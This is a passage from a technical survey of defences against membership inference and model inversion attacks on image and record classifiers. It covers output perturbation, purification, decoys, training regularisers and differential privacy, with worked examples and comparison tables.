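The first constraint keeps the predicted label the same. The second limits the distortion, measured as the sum of the absolute changes to the scores, to an average budget of $b$. The other two ensure that the result is still a valid list of probabilities.

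Suppose $g$ gives Ana's photograph an 80% chance of being a member. The provider searches for the smallest change to the scores that brings this to 50% and finds 57.4%, 20.8%, 12.3%, 6.1% and 3.4%. Ana still has the highest score. Her score has fallen by 15 points and the others have risen by 15 in total, so the distortion is 0.30. If the average distortion is limited to 0.15, the provider can add this noise only half the time, and the average of $g$ falls to 65%.

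Aiming for 50% is safer than making $g$ give the wrong answer, because an attacker who knew about the defence would reverse the answer. MemGuard also makes the same random choice each time it receives the same photograph. If the noise came and went, an attacker could send the photograph repeatedly, see both versions of the output and work out which was the true one.

On the records of places visited, five attacks had accuracies between 65% and 81% without MemGuard. With an average distortion of about 0.8, all five fell to 50%, no better than guessing. Two were adaptive, one using rounded scores and the other trained on scores with MemGuard's noise. Users still get the same label, but a distortion of 0.8 moves 40 percentage points of probability from some classes to others, which makes the scores much less informative.

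MemGuard is also slow, because it runs a search for every query. Yang and colleagues found that it made predictions take about 7,600 times as long.

Its main weakness is the constraint on the label. The target model in this test was right about 100% of its training records but only 60% of new ones. An attacker who knows a record's correct label can mark it as a member whenever the model gets it right. If half the records are members, the accuracy of this attack is

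$$\frac{1}{2} + \frac{\text{acc}_{\text{train}} - \text{acc}_{\text{test}}}{2},$$

or about 70% here, and MemGuard cannot lower it because it never changes a label. The formula gives 74% for the hospital records and 63% for the tissue images, about the same as the best attacks that Jia and colleagues tried on those models before adding the noise.

### Reading membership from the label

Choquette-Choo, Tramèr and colleagues (2020), in *Label-Only Membership Inference Attacks*, call this simple method the gap attack and show that an attacker can do better by sending altered copies of the record. Models tend to be more confident about members, and a confident prediction is harder to overturn. In logistic regression, a simple two-class model with a list of weights $w$, the link is exact. A record with score $p$ lies at a distance of

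$$\frac{1}{\|w\|}\,\log\frac{p}{1-p}$$

from the boundary where the label changes. If $\|w\|$ is 2, a score of 95% means a distance of 1.5 and a score of 99% a distance of 2.3. An attacker who can measure the distance therefore has the score. Choquette-Choo and colleagues expected a similar relationship to hold in deep networks.

The easiest way to estimate a record's distance from the decision boundary is to add random noise to the record many times and count how many copies keep its label. A record that keeps its label in 97 of 100 copies is more likely to be a member than one that keeps it in 70. A more precise method starts from an input with a different label and moves along the boundary towards the record, looking for the nearest point on it. The attacker uses a shadow model to decide how large a distance suggests membership.

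The table shows the accuracy of three attacks on models trained on different kinds of records. MemGuard had no effect on the gap attack or the noise attack, so each has one column.

| Private data | Gap attack | Scores, no defence | Scores, MemGuard | Noise and labels, with or without MemGuard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital records | 73.9% | 84.0% | 50.0% | 80.3% |
| Shopping records | 67.1% | 86.1% | 50.0% | 87.4% |
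| Places visited | 72.1% | 92.6% | 50.0% | 89.2% |
| Census records | 58.7% | 59.9% | 50.0% | 58.7% |

Against MemGuard, the attack on the scores did worse than the gap attack, which needs one query and no training. Choquette-Choo and colleagues recommend treating such a result as a warning sign, because a defence that pushes a score-based attack below the gap attack has hidden the signal in the scores but left it in the labels. They expected rounding, truncation and purified scores to fail in the same way.

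The noise attack used 10,000 queries in these tests. On small photographs, the boundary method needed about 2,500 queries per record, costing about $0.25, to match an attack that uses the scores. With fewer than 100 queries, label-only attacks still beat the gap attack by four points. A limit on queries per account may not help much, since an attacker can open several accounts.

These results overstate the danger for a well-trained model, because the models tested had between 1,600 and 10,000 training records each and were badly overfitted, as the gap attack's success shows. The figures are also only average accuracies. *OSLO* (2024), which presents a one-shot label-only attack, reports that earlier label-only attacks needed many queries and struggled to reach a high true-positive rate at a low false-positive rate. Hiding the scores may therefore protect individuals somewhat better than the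 table suggests, but it is not enough for a model that does much better on its training records than on new ones.

### Learned purification

Yang and colleagues use a small neural network (an autoencoder), the purifier $P$, to rewrite every list of scores before the service returns it. They train it on the scores of photographs that were not in the private data, so it learns the patterns typical of non-members and pulls every list towards them. The scores for Ana's photograph might become 70%, 19%, 8%, 2% and 1%, and other photographs of her would get nearly the same list whether or not they were in the training set.

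Training also prepares the purifier for an inversion attack. A second network, $H$, tries to rebuild the photograph $x$ from the purified scores, while $P$ learns to minimise

$$\|P(s)-s\| + \lambda\,\big(-\log P(s)_{y}\big) - \alpha\,\|H(P(s)) - x\|.$$

Here $y$ is the label the target model predicted. The first term keeps the scores close to the originals, the second preserves the label, and the third rewards $P$ when $H$ fails. In the full version, a GAN-style discriminator also learns to tell original lists from purified ones, which pushes $P$ to make its lists look genuine.

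The inversion attack in these tests tries to reconstruct one particular photograph, perhaps a customer's, from its scores, whereas the GAN attacks target a class. On FaceScrub, purification made the reconstruction error about four times larger, and the reconstructed faces lost much of their likeness. On small photographs of objects and on shopping records, the error grew by only 4% to 7%.

Purification lowered the accuracy of one membership attack on the FaceScrub classifier from 75% to 60%. The gap attack's accuracy stayed at 61%, as it did when Yang and colleagues returned only the label instead of the scores. The purifier thus removed roughly the advantage an attacker gained from seeing the scores as well as the label, but not the leakage from the label itself. It changed the scores by less than 5.5%, lowered the classifier's accuracy by less than 0.4 points and made predictions take 1.6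 times as long, so it burdens users far less than MemGuard does.

*Purifier* (2022) extends the method to leakage through the label. As Qiu and colleagues describe it, the defence swaps some labels so that members are treated like non-members. This can weaken the gap attack, but only by giving some users wrong answers where the model would have been right.

### Decoys made by a GAN

A provider can also mislead an inversion attack by adding fake images to the target model's training data. *A GAN-Based Defense Framework Against Model Inversion Attacks* (Gong, Wang and colleagues, 2023) describes NetGuard, which uses a GAN to make these images. The aim is to attach misleading features to the label that the provider wants to protect. If that label is Ana's, an attacker who searches for the face with the highest score for Ana should end up with a face that has the fake images' features.

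This defence requires further training, unlike rounding or MemGuard. To limit the loss of accuracy, both papers use continual learning, which trains a model in stages while preserving what it learned earlier. They report better protection than earlier defences on three face datasets, against attacks including KED-MI and MIRROR.

These attacks all predate the decoys, so they are a weak test of what an attacker who expects decoys could do. PPA, for instance, starts from many different faces for each person, and an attacker might notice if the results formed two groups. Decoys could also make the door classifier less secure, because if it gives a high score for Ana to a face that isn't hers, it might let in a stranger who resembles the decoy. Decoys do not address membership inference, because Ana's real photographs are still in the training data.

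### Attackers with the weights

Defences that run after the model do not protect it from an attacker who has its weights, because the attacker can compute the original scores and skip the extra step. Qiu and colleagues therefore treat these defences as invalid against white-box attacks. Published models and the shared models in federated learning are exposed in this way. Jia and colleagues also propose MemGuard for software on users' own devices, where it would work only until somebody extracted the model from the app. Decoys would remain, because they are part of the weights.

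Output defences look better when the attacker can only send queries. Qiu and colleagues tested several defences on a classifier of 100 people from FaceScrub and concluded that defending at the output works better than changing the training. SSD, a defence published in 2025, was especially effective against both score-based and label-only inversion. It limits how much the output varies between inputs of the same class. Faces that the model assigns to the same person then get similar outputs, which give the attacker's search little guidance.

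A defence must change some labels to disrupt a label-only attack, and this lowers accuracy. In the benchmark's test of a FaceScrub classifier, accuracy fell from 98.2% to 95.0% with SSD and to 94.6% with Purifier, about one extra mistake in every 30 photographs. Jia and colleagues had ruled out changing any labels because even a 1% loss may be intolerable in finance or healthcare.

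## Which changes to training reduce the leakage?

An attacker who has a model's weights can bypass anything the provider does to its outputs, so a defence against white-box attacks has to change the weights. Developers can do this by altering the loss, the labels, the photographs or the structure of the network before training. Most of these changes make the classifier somewhat less accurate, because it recognises people by the same features that an attacker wants to recover.

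### Penalising the link between photograph and prediction

Wang, Zhang and Jia (2020), in *Improving Robustness to Model Inversion Attacks via Mutual Information Regularization*, reasoned that inversion works because a model's prediction depends on its input. Their defence, MID, adds a penalty for that dependence to the usual classification loss $L$:

$$\min_f \; \mathbb{E}\big[L(y, f(x))\big] + \lambda\, I(X; \hat{Y}), \qquad I(X; \hat{Y}) = H(\hat{Y}) - H(\hat{Y} \mid X)$$

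$X$ is the photograph, $\hat{Y}$ is the prediction, and the mutual information $I$ measures how much the prediction reveals about the photograph. The entropy $H(\hat{Y})$ measures how much predictions vary across all photographs, and $H(\hat{Y} \mid X)$ measures how much they vary for a single photograph if the model is partly random. The penalty therefore pushes the model to give nearly the same scores to every photograph of Ana, and to make its scores slightly random. A model that gave everybody the same scores would have zero mutual information but would be useless, so the weight $\lambda$ has to balance privacy against accuracy.

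Nobody can compute this quantity exactly for a large neural network, so MID penalises something larger that is easier to estimate. It makes one hidden layer random. For each photograph, the network produces a mean $\mu$ and a standard deviation $\sigma$ for every number in that layer, then draws the number from the corresponding normal distribution. The prediction depends on the photograph only through this layer, so it cannot contain more information about the photograph than the layer does. The usual estimate of the layer's information charges each number

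$$\tfrac{1}{2}\big(\mu^2 + \sigma^2 - 1 - \log \sigma^2\big).$$

A precise, distinctive value with $\mu = 2$ and $\sigma = 0.5$ has a penalty of 2.32, while a vague one with $\mu = 0.5$ and $\sigma = 0.9$ has a penalty of 0.14. The network learns to pass on precise details only when they help it classify.

Wang and colleagues compared two face classifiers, each about 81% accurate, one trained with MID and the other with noisy training. GMI's reconstructions from the noisily trained model kept many of the target person's features, while those from the MID model looked almost completely different from the target. GMI was the strongest attack on deep networks at the time, but later attacks are far stronger.

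Peng, Lan and colleagues (2022), in *Bilateral Dependency Optimization*, objected that MID works against the classifier's own task, since a useful prediction has to depend on the input. When they raised the weight on a similar penalty from 5 to 20, a face classifier's accuracy fell from about 85% to about 0.15%. Their alternative, BiDO, applies the penalty to the hidden layers and adds a reward:

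$$L(\theta) + \lambda_x \sum_{j} d(X, Z_j) - \lambda_y \sum_{j} d(Z_j, Y)$$

$Z_j$ is the output of hidden layer $j$, $Y$ is the label, and $d$ measures dependence. The penalty limits how much detail about the photograph reaches each layer, and the reward keeps the information that identifies the person.

One of the two versions of BiDO measures dependence with the Hilbert–Schmidt independence criterion (HSIC). For a batch of $N$ photographs, the estimate is

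$$\text{HSIC}(X, Z_j) = \frac{1}{(N-1)^2}\operatorname{Tr}(K_X H K_{Z_j} H).$$

Each entry of $K_X$ is the similarity between two photographs, each entry of $K_{Z_j}$ is the similarity between their hidden representations, and $H$ subtracts the averages. The result is large when photographs that resemble each other also have similar representations. Suppose Ana and Ben pose in the same light, and Ana poses again in the dark. Penalising dependence on $X$ discourages the network from grouping the photographs by lighting, while rewarding dependence on $Y$ encourages it to group Ana's two photographs. Without the reward, this version learned almost nothing and recognised 0.8% of faces.

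On a CelebA classifier, BiDO reduced KED-MI's attack accuracy from 76% to 47%, while test accuracy fell from 86% to 80%. MID reduced attack accuracy only to 70%, with a test accuracy of 79%. BiDO was less effective against the variational attack, reducing its accuracy from 37% to 30% while test accuracy fell from 69% to 61%.

### Labels that go below zero

A classifier normally trains towards a target list with 1 for the right person and 0 for everyone else. Label smoothing, a common technique for improving accuracy and curbing overconfidence, mixes this list $y$ with equal shares for all $C$ classes:

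$$y^{\text{LS}} = (1-\alpha)\,y + \frac{\alpha}{C}$$

Struppek, Hintersdorf and Kersting (2023) found in *Be Careful What You Smooth For* that label smoothing makes model inversion easier when the smoothing factor $\alpha$ is positive and harder when it is negative. With three classes and $\alpha = 0.3$, smoothing changes the target (1, 0, 0) to (0.8, 0.1, 0.1). With $\alpha = -0.3$, the target becomes (1.2, −0.1, −0.1), so training also penalises any confidence in the wrong classes.

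The slope of the loss with respect to a class's logit equals the model's score for that class minus the target value. With ordinary labels, the slope for the right person approaches zero as the score approaches 100%. With the smoothed target of 0.8, it reaches zero at a score of 80%, and training pulls any higher score back down. With a target of 1.2, the slope never falls below 0.2 in size because no score can exceed 100%, so training keeps enlarging the logits and the model becomes extremely confident.

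Struppek and colleagues illustrated the effect with two-dimensional points from three classes. Their simple attack started from a point in one class and moved it until the model's confidence in another class exceeded 95%. The table shows how long the search took and how far from the nearest training point it ended.

| Training | Steps | Final distance |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary labels | 763 | 3.23 |
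| Positive smoothing (0.05) | 3,113 | 0.65 |
| Negative smoothing (−0.05) | 53 | Far from the training data |

Positive label smoothing leaves high scores only near the training data, so an attacker who finds a high-scoring input is also close to that data. Negative label smoothing gives high scores almost everywhere, so the attack stops just after it crosses into the target class.

They then ran PPA against ResNet-152 face classifiers trained with either positive smoothing ($\alpha = 0.1$) or negative smoothing ($\alpha = -0.05$). To keep training stable, they introduced the negative smoothing gradually after some ordinary training.

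| Training | FaceScrub, test | FaceScrub, attack | CelebA, test | CelebA, attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary labels | 94.9% | 94.3% | 87.1% | 81.8% |
| Positive smoothing | 97.4% | 95.2% | 95.1% | 92.9% |
| Negative smoothing | 91.5% | 14.3% | 83.6% | 26.4% |

Positive smoothing made the classifiers both more accurate and easier to attack, as Zhang and colleagues' theorem about predictive power suggests. It helped the attacker most when the classifier was trained on few photographs of each person. On the negatively smoothed model, the gradient kept changing direction between steps of the attack, and Struppek and colleagues attribute the attack's failures to this. Negative smoothing also makes the scores poor measures of confidence, so a door system could no longer rely on low scores to determine when to ask for a badge.

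### Freezing layers and removing shortcuts

*Model Inversion Robustness* (Ho, Koh and colleagues, 2024) proposed storing private information in fewer of the network's weights. Its defence, TL-DMI, first trains the whole network on a public dataset, such as photographs of objects, then freezes the early layers and trains only the last few on the private photographs. Many developers already start from a network trained on public data, so for them the defence adds no work and needs no new loss. BiDO, by contrast, requires a long search for its two loss weights and is sensitive to small changes in them.

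Ho and colleagues justified freezing the early layers with estimates of Fisher information, which measures how sharply a loss changes when a layer's weights change slightly. They used the ordinary classification loss for recognition, and the distance between the features of reconstructed faces and the average features of the person's real photographs for inversion. The first few layers mattered most for inversion and the last few for recognition. Early layers mostly detect edges and patches of colour, which are much the same in any photographs, so freezing them reduces accuracy only slightly.

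This defence protected better when the public data were less like the private data. Its benefit almost disappeared when Gemini judged the reconstructions.

Koh, Ho and colleagues (2024), in *On the Vulnerability of Skip Connections to Model Inversion Attacks*, changed the network's structure instead. Many deep networks have skip connections, which carry the input of a block of layers around the block and add it to the output. Without them, gradients tend to vanish on their way back through a deep network during training. An attacker needs the same gradients. For a block $g_i$ with input $z_i$ and derivative $g_i'$,

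$$z_{i+1} = z_i + g_i(z_i), \qquad \nabla_{z_i} L = \big(1 + g_i'(z_i)\big)\,\nabla_{z_{i+1}} L.$$

The 1 comes from the skip connection and lets the gradient through even when the block itself passes on very little. If each of three blocks has a derivative of 0.1, the gradient reaches the first block's input at 1.33 times its original size with skip connections and at 0.001 times without them.

Koh and colleagues removed the skip connections from one stage of a network at a time, trained each version on FaceScrub and attacked it with PPA. The table gives the attack accuracy.

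| Network | All connections | None in first stage | None in second stage | None in last stage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-34 | 90.8% | 83.3% | 77.9% | 80.6% |
| ResNet-50 | 82.8% | 73.2% | 78.8% | 68.4% |
| DenseNet-121 | 88.1% | 61.7% | 55.2% | 24.5% |

The skip connections in the last stage mattered most in two of these networks, though not in ResNet-34. The RoLSS defence therefore removes only those connections, which limits the loss of accuracy. One variant weakens the connections instead of removing them, and another trains the network in two stages to recover accuracy. Removing the connections after training does not help. RepVGG can merge them into ordinary layers, but the merged network computes the same function, so the attacker gets the same gradients.

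LoFT (2025) restricts the features that a classifier uses to tell people apart. A ResNet-152 represents each face as 2,048 numbers before its last layer. LoFT filters these features down to a low rank, so they can vary in only a few independent directions. The idea is that features that vary in more directions carry more detail for an attacker to recover.

### Incomplete faces and false trails

Random erasing blanks out a random patch of a training image while keeping its label. Developers have long used it to help classifiers recognise partly hidden objects. *Random Erasing vs. Model Inversion* (2025) presents it as a privacy defence, MIDRE. If the door classifier trains on Ana's photograph with the mouth missing one time and an eye missing the next, it has to recognise her from what remains. In models trained this way, the model's features for reconstructed faces differ markedly from its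 features for the private photographs. The attacker can evidently obtain a high score for Ana with a picture whose features are quite different from those of her real ones.

Trap-MID, which Liu and Chen published in 2024, defends against model inversion by planting a deliberate backdoor, or trapdoor, in the classifier. The developer chooses a faint pattern, or trigger, for each person and trains the classifier to give that person's label to any photograph containing the pattern. An inversion attack on Ana's class should then drift towards her trigger instead of her face, because adding the pattern raises the score more easily than getting her features right.

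NetGuard's decoys rely on a similar deception. Trap-MID has a similar drawback for a door system, because anyone who learns Ana's trigger might be able to make the classifier identify them as Ana.

### The defences in one test

*Confidently Wrong* compared most of these defences under the same conditions, with a ResNet-152 trained on FaceScrub as the target model, the standard version of PPA as the attack, and an ordinary Inception-v3 network as the evaluator.

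| Defence | Change to training | Test accuracy | Attack accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 96.4% | 85.9% |
| BiDO | Loss | 92.5% | 49.4% |
| MIDRE | Photographs | 90.6% | 23.3% |
| Negative smoothing | Labels | 92.2% | 16.0% |
| TL-DMI | Layers trained | 91.7% | 25.9% |
| Trap-MID | Photographs and loss | 93.1% | 70.4% |
| LoFT | Features | 94.8% | 25.1% |

LoFT offered the best compromise in this table, losing 1.6 points of test accuracy. Negative smoothing gave the strongest protection but raised the classifier's error rate from 3.6% to 7.8%. In the same study, an ordinary training technique called Mixup reduced the attack's success rate to 10.9%.

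The defences reduced test accuracy more on CelebA. An undefended ResNet-152 reached 91.8%, but models trained with MIDRE, TL-DMI or LoFT reached only 75% to 77%. Negative smoothing kept accuracy at 86.9% and reduced the attack's success rate from 73.3% to 37.3%. LoFT's small loss of accuracy on FaceScrub therefore does not carry over to every dataset.

Other studies of the same network, dataset and attack report quite different results. Torp, Smith and Breuer (2026) tested seven defences, including MID and RoLSS, in *Reducing Information Dependency Does Not Cause Training Data Privacy*. The table compares the attack accuracies they measured with those from the other two studies.

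| Defence | *Confidently Wrong* | Torp and colleagues | Struppek and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 86% | 88% | 94% |
| MID | – | 39% | 92% |
| BiDO | 49% | 78% | 45% |
| Negative smoothing | 16% | 16% | 14% |
| TL-DMI | 26% | 19% | – |
| Trap-MID | 70% | 40% | – |
| RoLSS | – | 47% | – |

Developers can set each defence to be stronger or weaker, so some variation in the results is natural. But a stronger setting should also lower test accuracy, and the largest gaps do not fit that pattern. BiDO's test accuracy was 92.5% in one study and 92.8% in another, yet the attack succeeded 49% of the time in the first and 78% in the second. MID had higher test accuracy (95.0% against 91.1%) and much less leakage in Torp and colleagues' test than in another study. Differences in implementation or settings probably explain these gaps. The results for negative smoothing and TL-DMI are much more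 consistent, at least against standard PPA and with this kind of evaluator.

As a control, Torp and colleagues also stopped training an undefended model early, when its test accuracy was 91.7% instead of 95.8%. Attack accuracy was 63% on this model, compared with 88% on the fully trained one. A defence that lowers test accuracy by four points should therefore reduce attack accuracy below 63%, not just below 88%, to show that it does more than weaken the classifier. TL-DMI and negative smoothing do so easily. Torp and colleagues' version of BiDO does not, although its test accuracy was about one point higher than the control's.

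### Reducing overfitting

Early stopping is mainly known as a way to reduce overfitting, and so to defend against membership inference. The developer tests the model on held-out records during training and stops when its performance on them no longer improves. Suppose a model would reach 100% accuracy on its training records if training continued, but is stopped at 75%, and that it gets 60% of new records right in both cases. Stopping early then lowers the gap attack's accuracy from 70% to 57.5%.

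Weight decay adds a penalty to the training loss that grows with the squares of the weights. Smaller weights produce less extreme scores. In logistic regression, halving all the weights halves the logit, so a score of 99% becomes 91%, and a training record stands out less. Dropout switches off a random share of the network's units at each training step, which makes it harder for a few units to memorise a particular record. *ML-Leaks* proposed dropout as a defence for this reason.

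These methods reduce the average difference between members and non-members, but they do not guarantee protection for any one record. A blurred photograph of a cat in a hat may still influence the model far more than a typical one. The strength of the method also matters. Choquette-Choo and colleagues tested a range of defences against their label-only attacks, and only strong weight decay and differentially private training stopped every attack.

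These defences also do little to prevent model inversion, because even a face-recognition model that does not overfit has to learn what each person looks like. Wang and colleagues found that inversion worked about equally well on training records and on new records from the same population.

### A classifier trained against its attacker

Nasr, Shokri and Houmansadr (2018), in *Machine Learning with Membership Privacy using Adversarial Regularization*, built a membership attack into training. The classifier $f$ trains alongside an attack network $h$, which sees a record, its label and the classifier's scores, and estimates the probability that the record is a member:

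$$\min_f \left( L_D(f) + \lambda \max_h \; \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}_{D}\big[\log h(x, y, f(x))\big] + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}_{D'}\big[\log\big(1 - h(x, y, f(x))\big)\big] \right)$$

$L_D$ is the ordinary loss on the training set $D$, and $D'$ is a reference set of similar records that the classifier does not learn to label. Training alternates between the attack network, which learns to tell $D$ from $D'$, and the classifier, which learns to label $D$ correctly while making that distinction harder.

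The inner part is the GAN objective with the attack network in place of the discriminator and the classifier in place of the generator. Suppose the attack network $h$ assigns members an 80% probability of membership and non-members 20%. Its gain is $\log 0.8$, or −0.22. If the classifier's scores carry no sign of membership, the best $h$ can do is output 50% every time, for a gain of −0.69. With $\lambda = 1$, removing the difference between members and non-members therefore improves the classifier's training objective as long as its classification loss rises by less than 0.47.

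In a GAN, the real images stay fixed while the generator's images move towards them, but here the classifier can change its scores on both members and non-members. It can become less confident about members, more confident about non-members, or both. This works much like other regularisation, and Nasr and colleagues describe their method as a strong regulariser. In their tests it brought membership attacks close to random guessing with little loss of classifier accuracy.

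The protection depends on how good the attack network is and on having enough spare data for $D'$. Song and Mittal later compared the method with early stopping in *Systematic Evaluation of Privacy Risks of Machine Learning Models* (2020) and found that it had no clear advantage. A developer with limited time could reasonably start with early stopping and strong weight decay.

### Protecting a GAN

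A GAN trained on a hospital's patient scans also needs protection, and ordinary regularisation has not worked well. Hayes and colleagues reported that the defences they tried failed to stop their attacks, made the GANs less stable or worsened their samples.

PrivGAN, which Mukherjee and colleagues published in 2021, applies the idea of adversarial regularisation. The developer splits the training records into $N$ parts and trains a separate generator $G_i$ and discriminator $D_i$ on each. A further network, the privacy discriminator $D_p$, looks at a generated image and guesses which generator made it. If $V(G_i, D_i)$ is the usual GAN objective for pair $i$ and $D_p^i$ is the probability that $D_p$ gives to generator $i$, the full objective is

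$$\min_{G_1, \dots, G_N} \; \max_{D_1, \dots, D_N,\, D_p} \; \sum_{i=1}^{N} \Big( V(G_i, D_i) + \lambda\, \mathbb{E}_z\big[\log D_p^i(G_i(z))\big] \Big).$$

Suppose the hospital splits its scans into two halves, and one patient in the first half has an unusual scar. If the first generator learns to reproduce the scar, the privacy discriminator can recognise its images, and the extra term penalises the generator. Both generators can therefore lower their loss by producing only features that the two halves share. A larger weight $\lambda$ strengthens this penalty but can reduce image quality.

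Splitting the records also leaves each generator with less training data, and GANs memorise small training sets more easily. The extra term has to offset this added memorisation before it provides any net protection. For a hospital with only 512 scans, collecting more data could matter more than the choice of objective.

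## When does differential privacy help?

Researchers test the defences described so far against known attacks, so a stronger attack can overturn their results. Differential privacy sets a limit that holds against every attack, including those not yet invented. It limits what a model reveals about a single record, so it is useful against membership inference but much less so against model inversion.

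### The guarantee

The definition compares training on two datasets that differ in one record, such as one photograph of Ana. A training algorithm $M$ is $(\epsilon, \delta)$-differentially private if, for any two such datasets $D$ and $D'$ and any set $S$ of possible trained models,

$$P[M(D) \in S] \le e^{\epsilon}\, P[M(D') \in S] + \delta.$$

The budget $\epsilon$ limits how much the record can change the outcome, and a smaller budget is stricter. Including the record can multiply the probability of any outcome by at most $e^{\epsilon}$, which is about 2.72 when $\epsilon = 1$. If training produces a certain kind of model 10% of the time without Ana's photograph, it produces that kind at most about 27% of the time with it.

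The parameter $\delta$ allows for rare failures and must be much smaller than $1/n$, where $n$ is the number of records. An algorithm that published each record with probability $1/n$ would satisfy the definition with $\epsilon = 0$ and $\delta = 1/n$, yet it would expose one record on average.

Differential privacy's guarantee holds only if training is random. As Balle, Cherubin and Hayes (2022) point out in *Reconstructing Training Data with Informed Adversaries*, if training were deterministic, an attacker who knew every record except one photograph could train one model with the photograph and one without it, and check which matched the published model.

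### Training with noise

*Deep Learning with Differential Privacy* (2016) set out a way to train deep networks under this guarantee, known as DP-SGD. It changes ordinary training in two ways. The developer limits how far any one record can push the weights, then adds enough random noise to hide a push of that size. Hayes, Mahloujifar and Balle (2023), in *Bounding Training Data Reconstruction in DP-SGD*, write each step as

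$$g = \sum_{x \in B} \text{clip}_C\big(\nabla_\theta L(\theta, x)\big) + \mathcal{N}(0,\, C^2\sigma^2 I), \qquad \text{clip}_C(v) = \frac{v}{\max\{1,\, \|v\|/C\}}.$$

The batch $B$ includes each training record with probability $q$. Clipping shortens any gradient longer than $C$ and leaves the others unchanged. With $C = 1$, the gradient (3, 4), whose length is 5, becomes (0.6, 0.8). The last term adds normally distributed noise with standard deviation $C\sigma$ to every entry of the sum. Ana's photograph can therefore move the sum by at most 1, while the noise moves each entry by about $\sigma$.

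Every step uses up some of the budget. After $T$ steps the total is roughly

$$\epsilon \approx \frac{q\sqrt{T \log(1/\delta)}}{\sigma}.$$

With $q = 1\%$, 10,000 steps, $\sigma = 1$ and $\delta = 10^{-5}$, this gives an $\varepsilon$ of about 3.4. Doubling the noise halves $\varepsilon$, and training for four times as long doubles it. Developers use software that computes tighter values.

The guarantee covers all the noisy gradients and the final weights. It also covers anything later computed from them, a property called post-processing. White-box access therefore doesn't let an attacker bypass the protection, as it could with output perturbation, because the noise is already part of the weights.

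### The limit on membership inference

The definition leads directly to a limit on membership inference. Let $S$ be the set of models that would make the attacker mark Ana's photograph as a member. If the photograph was in the training data, the chance of getting such a model is the attacker's true-positive rate (TPR). If it was not, the chance is the false-positive rate (FPR). Substituting these into the definition gives

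$$\text{TPR} \le e^{\epsilon}\,\text{FPR} + \delta.$$

*That which we call private* (2019) uses this bound to limit the attacker's advantage. *Bayesian Estimation of Differential Privacy* (2022) gives a tighter limit, $(e^{\epsilon} - 1 + 2\delta)/(e^{\epsilon} + 1)$, which some attackers can reach. The table shows both limits without the tiny contribution of $\delta$.

| Budget $\epsilon$ | Highest TPR at an FPR of 0.1% | Highest advantage at any FPR |
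|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.27% | 46 points |
| 2 | 0.74% | 76 points |
| 4 | 5.5% | 96 points |
| 8 | No useful limit | 99.9 points |

At $\epsilon = 8$ the formula gives an upper limit of 298% on the TPR, which rules nothing out because a TPR can't exceed 100%. Applying the definition to the models that make the attacker answer "non-member" gives a second limit of 99.97%, which rules out almost nothing.

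The attacker in the earlier example has 100,000 patient files, 1,000 of them from the training set. At an FPR of 0.1%, the attacker wrongly marks 99 patients as members. Under a privacy budget of 1, they can correctly mark fewer than three on average, so a marked patient has less than a 3% chance of being a member, compared with 50% for the undefended model.

These limits assume the worst case, an attacker who knows every record except the one in question. *Why Does Differential Privacy with Large Epsilon Defend Against Practical Membership Inference* (2024) considers a weaker attacker, who has a pool of records and knows that the developer trained on half of them, but not which half. It constructs an algorithm that has no finite $\epsilon$ but limits this attacker to two-thirds accuracy. A model with a large $\epsilon$ may therefore resist realistic attacks, but the developer has to test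 this, because the guarantee does not cover it.

### Why the guarantee does not cover inversion

Suppose Ana has 30 photographs in the training data. Differential privacy ensures that the model would be much the same without any one of them, but the other 29 still show what she looks like, so an inversion attack may still work.

Training with differential privacy does not always prevent model inversion attacks on a class, as Zhang and colleagues showed with handwritten digits. Mokhtari, Kodeiri and colleagues (2026) later overstated its protection against these attacks when they wrote, in *Rethinking Benchmarks for Differentially Private Image Classification*, that it provably prevents model inversion, along with membership inference and the extraction of training data.

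Zhang and colleagues trained classifiers of the digits 0 to 4 with DP-SGD at four noise levels, giving privacy budgets of 9.89, 4.94, 0.98 and 0.10. The attacker had public images of the digits 5 to 9 and a private image with its centre covered, and used the GAN attack to fill in the missing part. At every budget, the attack was more accurate than a control that filled in the digit from public data alone. Tightening the budget from 0.98 to 0.10 made the attack slightly more successful. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a model which learns less from each image may learn the general features of a class better.

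*GAMIN* (2019) reached a similar result with black-box access. The attack trains a generator together with a surrogate of the target model. Against a differentially private digit classifier with a privacy budget of 2.9 and 89% test accuracy, the surrogate copied the target as faithfully as it did without privacy. The attack converged less closely, but volunteers could still recognise digits in the results.

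Neither experiment shows a breach of anyone's privacy, since the general shape of a digit is not secret. Zhang and colleagues also gave their attacker part of the image. They wanted to test faces but found it difficult to train a useful face classifier with differential privacy, so the experiments do not show how well noisy training would protect a class that contains one person's photographs.

### From one photograph to one person

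The definition does give some protection to groups of records. Removing Ana's 30 photographs one at a time changes the probability of any outcome by a factor of up to $e^{\epsilon}$ each time, and the factors multiply:

$$\underbrace{e^{\epsilon} \times e^{\epsilon} \times \cdots \times e^{\epsilon}}_{30\text{ times}} = e^{30\epsilon}.$$

A per-photo budget of 1 therefore becomes a budget of 30 for Ana as a person, which allows the probability of an output to change by a factor of about 10 trillion. The allowance for failures, $\delta$, also grows, from $10^{-5}$ per photo to far above 1, so no formal guarantee remains. Ana's 30 photos match the average per private person in the CelebA experiments. Zhang and colleagues' digits have about 7,000 images in each class, so even a budget of 0.1 per image becomes 700 for the whole class.

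A developer can instead define the guarantee per person, so that the two datasets being compared differ in all of one person's records. DP-SGD then has to clip each person's combined contribution rather than each photograph's. Like participant-level noise in federated learning, this approach suits classes that many people share, such as a common disease.

Differential privacy does not suit a classifier with one class per person. Suppose the model must tell 1,000 people apart and would have a 0.1% chance of naming Ana correctly if it trained without her photographs. Under a person-level privacy budget of 1, that chance can rise to at most about 0.27%, even if the model trains on them. To recognise her 90% of the time, the model needs a budget of at least $\log 900$, or 6.8. A developer could avoid this conflict between privacy and accuracy with a system that compares embeddings, because Ana's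 photographs need not be in its training data. Her stored embedding would still need protecting.

*Deep Learning Model Inversion Attacks and Defenses* (2025), a survey, describes a 2020 scheme that extends differential privacy to whole classes or subclasses to stop inversion, and reports a good balance between privacy and accuracy. This approach is limited when each class is one person because, as the calculation above shows, a classifier that recognises the person well cannot also have a strict class-level privacy budget.

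### Reconstructing a single record

Differential privacy is much better at preventing an attacker from reconstructing a single record. Balle and colleagues studied an attacker who has the model's weights and every training record except one, and wants to recover it. The attacker trains many shadow models, each on the known records plus a different substitute for the missing one. The attacker then uses these models to train another network to reconstruct the missing record from a model's weights.

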